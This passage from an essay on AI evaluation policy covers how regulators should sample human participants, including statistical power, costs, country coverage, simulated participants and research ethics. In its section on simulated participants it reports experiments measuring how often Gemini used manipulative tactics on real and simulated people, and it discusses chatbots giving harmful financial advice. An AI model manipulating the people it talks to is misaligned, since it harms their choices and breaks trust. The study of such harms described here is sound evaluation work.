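| The most susceptible group (first-time borrowers) | 12 | Yes |
| A spread of countries, judged separately | UK 2, India 4, Brazil 5 | In India and Brazil |

### Choosing a target population

The case for sampling residents is mostly legal. A British regulator answers to the British public and has no authority over lending in India. But if every regulator reasoned this way, evaluations would cover only people in countries with an active AI regulator, who are a twentieth of the users in this case.

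Actual users are the people the chatbot affects directly, and the developer knows roughly where they live and could recruit them inside the product. But a new product has no users yet, and some people who had bad experiences with an established one have already stopped using it. A sample of users can also be narrow. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a two-week trial of warnings about AI risks, accepted only Prolific members who said they used chatbots for at least an hour a day. It observed their real conversations, which are much closer to normal use than a 15-minute task, but only 45 people completed it, all in the United States.

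"Everyone affected" includes people who never open the chatbot, such as a wife who must help repay her husband's loan, or citizens governed by a party that won with the help of persuasive AI. This population has the strongest moral case but is the hardest to study. An experiment on individuals can measure what users do, but someone must then estimate the consequences for others. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulation experiments only partly address harm to groups or society.

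Testing the most susceptible people takes few participants, because large effects are easy to detect. But a regulator could not sensibly ban every system that has a large effect on some group, because any product probably has a large effect on some small group. The regulator would have to set a minimum group size for a ban or require protection for the affected group alone, such as a warning for first-time borrowers.

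Recruiting from several countries prevents a good average from hiding a bad result in one of them. India and Brazil would be the obvious choices here, since they have 80% of the users. A developer with users in 100 countries would have a harder choice, and might add the country whose people differ most from existing participants in language or experience with AI.

For harm to individuals, the best default seems to be a sample of the people expected to use the system, with separate results for the countries that have the most users. A national regulator can add its own residents if they are too few to appear in such a sample. This default would already force the imagined developer to recruit outside Prolific, which accepts residents of 36 countries, including Brazil and the United Kingdom but not India or any country in Africa. Other services, including User Interviews, cover both of the chatbot's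 main markets (*Supported Countries for Participant Recruitment*).

### Does finding no harm clear a system?

Regulators can use a convenience sample to detect a harm, but not to rule it out for groups the sample leaves out. If the British test had found a 10-point effect, the regulator could have demanded changes without knowing the Indian figure. If the test had found an effect of zero, the regulator would have learned very little about India.

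This suggests regulators should accept reports of danger from any sample, but claims of safety only for the populations that developers tested. Such a rule would remove an incentive to test people who are unlikely to be harmed, because a reassuring result would apply only to them.

The first limit of this argument is the risk of false alarms. Akbulut and colleagues measured 12 outcomes. If a harmless system has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent tests, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm here to 6%. But an evaluator would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real harm. It would be cheaper to repeat the test on new people after a first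 alarm, with the failed outcome named in advance.

False alarms also harm people. If the chatbot steers some Indian users away from moneylenders who charge ruinous interest, withdrawing it by mistake would take that help away. A regulator who counts only the harm from releasing a bad system will ask for too much evidence.

A real effect may also occur only in unusual participants. The chatbot might raise the rate of bad choices by 10 percentage points among people who trust it completely, and affect nobody else. If these people make up 30% of a platform sample but 1% of users, the experiment will show an average effect of 3 points when the true average among users is 0.1. That 1% would still be 400,000 people, so the regulator shouldn't ignore the effect, but warning them may be better than a ban. The experimental setting can also exaggerate harm, because paid participants have to finish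 the conversation, whereas real users may leave before the chatbot gives its bad advice.

A reassuring result is still useful because it sets an upper limit on the harm, at least for the people tested. The evaluator should report that limit instead of writing "no significant effect". With 393 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the British effect of 2 points would run from about −4 to 8. The test therefore doesn't show that the chatbot is safe even in Britain, because the true effect could easily be above 3 points. A margin of error of one point either way would require about 25,000 people.

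Rare harms are hard to rule out. Even if none of the participants in a perfect random sample of 1,000 suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 120,000 people among 40 million users. Since no study can prove complete safety, a regulator has to decide how high a rate of undetected harm it will tolerate.

### How many people does it take?

Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting it,

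people needed in each group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

With d = 0.2, conventionally a small effect, this gives about 393 people in each group, or 786 in total. Detecting a difference of that size between two countries takes about four times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why for an experiment with N people, divided equally between two populations and between treatment and control:

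standard error of the average effect = 2σ / √N

standard error of the difference between the two effects = 4σ / √N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The difference between countries has twice the error because each country's effect comes from only half the people, and subtracting one uncertain effect from another adds their uncertainties. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, here about 3,144. If the difference is half as large, it takes another four times as many, or sixteen times the original sample:

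| Effect in country A | Effect in country B | Average | Difference | People needed for the average | People needed for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 786 | 786 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 786 | 3,144 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 786 | 12,576 |

The middle row resembles the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which the effect was more than three times as large in Canada as in the United States. Gelman considers the bottom row a more reasonable default, because an effect that varied that much would not be worth calling general. Both rows are assumptions about differences that nobody has measured yet.

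A regulator who demanded country comparisons from small studies could make things worse. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference between countries half as large. In Gelman's simulation, the differences that such a study finds significant are on average more than three times the true size. Developers would mostly report that countries do not differ, and occasionally report a gap much larger than the real one.

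A regulator needs to know whether the effect in India is acceptable, which requires an adequate sample in India but no comparison with Britain. It rarely needs to know whether the two countries differ.

### What does it cost?

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour. Prolific adds a fee of about 43% for companies or 33% for universities and charities. At $12 an hour, a company pays about $2.86 for each person who completes a ten-minute study. Quotas for a "representative" sample cost nothing extra. The AIMS researchers, who used both kinds of sample, roughly estimated that commercial quota panels cost 40–50% more than Prolific and take about twice as long.

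Probability panels are much more expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, charges $37,000 for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 adults and $49,500 for 1,500. The table uses these prices, but they are for ordinary questionnaires, and a survey with a live chatbot might cost more.

| Purpose | People | Prolific | Commercial quota panel | Probability panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of 0.2 in one country | 786 | $2,200 | About $3,300 | $37,000 for 1,000 people |
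| Difference of 0.2 between two countries | 3,144 | $9,000 | About $13,000 | $99,000 for 1,500 people in each |
| Difference of 0.1 between two countries | 12,576 | $36,000 | About $52,000 | More than 6,000 people in each |

In the bottom row, panel size is an obstacle as well as money. RAND's panel has 13,000 adult members, so one experiment would occupy almost half of them. Prices will differ in India and Brazil, and the table leaves out translation costs and study designers' salaries.

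Data collection need not take long. The large British persuasion experiments recruited about 500 Prolific members a day. The survey organisation NORC runs a shared survey of 1,000 American adults, drawn from a probability panel, every two weeks. Clients submit questions by Friday and receive the results on Tuesday. They must buy at least three questions, and the first five cost $1,000 each. A conversation with a chatbot would not fit into that format, but for $3,000 an evaluator could find out how many Americans have used one and then set matching quotas on a cheaper platform. Shared surveys also exist in the imagined chatbot's main markets. Synoint's *Countries schedule pricing and target group* lists them in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for €250 per question in each country, including translation, with a minimum of five questions. The respondents are members of online panels, so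 such a survey would provide little information about people who are rarely online.

### Which rules could regulators adopt?

The lightest rule is disclosure. The developer could keep its British sample but would have to state that it had no evidence about India or Brazil. Disclosure costs almost nothing, and journalists, customers and foreign regulators could use the information. But it would produce no new evidence, and a company might disclose the same gap every year. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats disclosure as the lowest of four levels of openness, below sharing the data, having an independent party verify the work, and having others repeat it.

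Regulators could also require quotas that include familiarity with AI, where platform samples differ most worryingly from the public. This would stop a developer from testing a product for beginners on people who use AI every day. The quotas would need frequent updating, and a developer could fill them with the few beginners who enjoy online studies. They would make a sample more representative within a country but wouldn't add people from countries the developer left out.

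Regulators have good reason to require a probability sample when an evaluation estimates how common something is in the general public, such as the share of adults who have followed dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, because volunteer panels can get such figures badly wrong. They have less reason to require one when the evaluation measures a treatment effect, because random assignment partly protects that estimate. The developer might then get more useful evidence by spending the $37,000 on covering several countries or several kinds of conversation.

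A minimum set of countries and languages would make the imagined developer test in India and Brazil, where recruiting 786 people in each would cost perhaps $6,500. A fixed rule, such as "at least one country on every continent", would be easy to check, but developers would choose the places where recruitment is cheapest. It would be better to base the rule on use, for example by requiring every country with at least a tenth of the users and every language with at least a tenth of the conversations. Testing only English speakers in India would then not satisfy the rule if most users there wrote in Hindi.

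A bridging study, the small local experiment that drug regulators sometimes request, suits a product that spreads gradually. The developer would test in its first market and repeat the experiment when a new country passed a set number of users. This spares developers the cost of studying markets they never enter. But the repeat study could come too late, because a chatbot can gain millions of users in a week if a phone company adds it to every contract. Regulators should require the study before any planned expansion of that kind.

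These rules work best together. Disclosure takes little enough effort that regulators can require it of everyone. They should add quotas for AI familiarity and tests in the main user countries once a product has many users or its developer claims it is safe for the public. They can reserve probability samples for claims about how common something is.

### Objections to stricter rules

New studies would delay releases, as developers will object, if each country's study had to wait for the last one to finish, but evaluators can run them at the same time. Recruitment takes days. Translation and ethical review take longer, so a company should prepare those before the model is ready. For a low-stakes product, the regulator could allow release to a limited number of users while the studies continue.

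Secrecy is a more serious problem, because thousands of strangers could talk to an unreleased model and describe it online, but companies already take this risk. Akbulut and colleagues report that results from their experiments appeared in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that accompanies a model's release, so some crowdworkers presumably used the model before the public did. Evaluators can also hide the model's name. The objection is strongest for uplift studies, where the model's answers may be dangerous.

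The costs would fall hardest on small developers. A $37,000 survey is trivial for a large AI company but takes a month's budget at a start-up. Regulators could exempt products with few users, or pay for standing panels in several countries that any developer could use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concedes that its 33 guidelines would burden some teams. It argues against letting those teams follow only a few, since a strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, and instead proposes free templates, sample-size calculators and training. It also notes that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, which is a good reason not to write all of them into law.

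Better samples may hardly change the results, which is the best objection to requiring them. Many replicated survey experiments found similar effects in different samples, and Holzmeister and colleagues found that study design mattered more than population. A regulator should therefore skip a new study when no plausible difference between countries could reverse the decision. But a study can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to change the decision. One that costs $9,000 and has a 1% chance of preventing a mistake pays for itself if the mistake would cost more than $900,000, or about two cents for each of the chatbot's 40 million users.

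### Can simulated participants replace people?

Some researchers have a language model play the participant instead of recruiting people. The evaluator gives the model a description, such as "a 30-year-old shopkeeper in Brazil", and has it answer questions or talk to the system under test. This is cheap and fast, and it puts no participants at risk. Akbulut and colleagues used this method partly because they could give Gemini harsher instructions than would be acceptable with real people.

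Their results show that simulation can greatly overstate how often a model manipulates people. When they told Gemini to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated people contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. Without that instruction, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think simulated people probably behave differently in conversation. They used only four invented characters, one for each combination of high or low expertise and high or low resistance, and did not match them to the participants. Simulation did get the direction of the instruction's effect right, as the rate of manipulation roughly tripled with both simulated and real people. These figures describe only Gemini's behaviour, so they are not evidence of whether anyone would have changed their mind.

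Simulated survey answers have a mixed record at capturing differences between countries. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared answers from two small 2024 models with real answers to 42 questions in 30 European countries. When the models were given only a person's sex, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding further personal details did not consistently improve it. The models apparently applied the same assumptions about a country to everyone in it. Averaging the real answers from a country's neighbours estimated its answers more accurately than the models did. On some questions, the models ranked countries in reverse order until Wang labelled the ends of the scale in words.

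Other tests gave similar results, with exceptions. Wang cites a 2025 study of five countries by Boelaert and colleagues, in which models gave nearly the same spread of answers whichever social group they were told to imitate. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that simulated answers leaned towards those of WEIRD populations, even when the prompt named another country, and varied too little within each country. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), only DeepSeek ranked older and younger people's loneliness correctly in all four European countries tested. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), however, found that some models preserved a meaningful part of the differences between the 27 EU countries. Claude did so for use of AI, although it underestimated average use.

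Evaluations with live conversations have the same problem. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria ask an AI agent to handle shopping requests such as returning an order. They grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with real and simulated users. Among people aged 18 to 34, the average gap between the two rates was 13.0 percentage points for white speakers of standard American English, and 18.9 for both black Americans who spoke African American English and Indians. Simulation can therefore fail as badly within a country as between countries. Changing the model that simulated the user moved the success rate by up to nine percentage points.

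Simulated users were also too polite and too competent. They used phrases such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as people did. In a sample of failed tasks, the user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the real conversations but only 40.0% of the simulated ones. An evaluator looking for over-reliance would therefore miss many of the misunderstandings that cause it.

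The best evidence for simulation comes from predicting treatment effects. Wang cites Ashokkumar and colleagues, who showed that GPT-4 can predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. That is encouraging for similar experiments in the United States but does not establish that a model can predict effects in India. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of opinion matched people's only when the models started from realistic opinions. An evaluator would have to survey real people to learn those opinions, which removes part of the saving.

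Regulators should therefore use simulation to find faulty instructions or an obviously manipulative model before anyone is exposed to it, but they should not count a good result as clearance. A developer who wants to rely more on simulation could first validate it against people from the country in question. *PRISM-X* offers a suitable design, in which each human participant has a simulated twin. In one version, the twin ranks the conversations that the person had, and in the other it has its own conversations. Comparing the two versions would show whether simulation goes wrong in judging conversations or in conducting them.

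### Is it ethical to test manipulation in poorer countries?

Requiring tests in India and Brazil means researchers will deceive some people there. In DeepMind's policy experiments, researchers led participants to believe that the fictitious campaign groups were partners in the study, and barred participants from leaving the browser window to check. They revealed the truth afterwards with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. An ethics board within the company, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

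One objection to requiring foreign testing is that companies from rich countries would be using poorer people as cheap test subjects. Whether the testing is fair depends on who benefits. If 20 million Indians will use the chatbot anyway, misleading 800 of them for half an hour, with their consent to take part and an explanation at the end, seems much better than exposing all 20 million to an untested system. That defence fails if the developer recruits in India only because it is cheap and then sells the product in Britain, or if it would release the chatbot in India whatever the result. A regulator who requires foreign testing should therefore also require the developer to act on the results and share them with the local authorities.

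Seshadri and colleagues paid everyone the same amount in all four countries and regard this as fair. But the same sum can represent many times more working hours in a poor country, and people who need it may feel unable to quit a distressing study. Paying much less would draw accusations of exploitation. Evaluators can reduce the pressure to continue by letting participants who stop early keep the full payment, including any bonus at stake.

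Local reviewers should also approve the study, because a foreign board may not realise that a topic is dangerous or humiliating. An invented scheme for cancelling farm debts might not harm a student in Leeds but could be cruel to an indebted farmer in Maharashtra. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented funds and supplements. The debriefing must also correct participants' false beliefs, so evaluators could contact them again a week later and correct any that remain.

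### What every report should disclose

Reports often omit basic facts about participants, sometimes because nobody kept them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a study run on Prolific in July and August 2026, states openly that it has no complete counts of the people recruited, withdrawn or rejected, and that its records do not establish random assignment. Such facts are easy to record during a study and may be impossible to recover later. Every report on a human-participant evaluation should state:

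- the target population, and the countries, languages and groups about which the study has no evidence
- the sampling frame, the recruitment dates, the wording of the advertisement and every filter on who could take part
- how many people started, failed a check, withdrew and remained in the analysis, for each country and experimental group
- participants' age, schooling and experience with AI, next to the best available figures for the target population
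- which model and instructions the evaluator used, and whether the control group could use other AI systems
- who translated the materials and how the evaluator tested them
- payments and bonuses in local currency, and how long an average local worker takes to earn them
- the outcome in each experimental group in each country, as well as the difference between groups, with margins of error
- how large a harm, or a difference between countries, the study could have missed
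- how the evaluator looked for AI-written answers, and whether any participants were simulated
- who paid for the study, who approved it, how it deceived participants and how it corrected the deception afterwards
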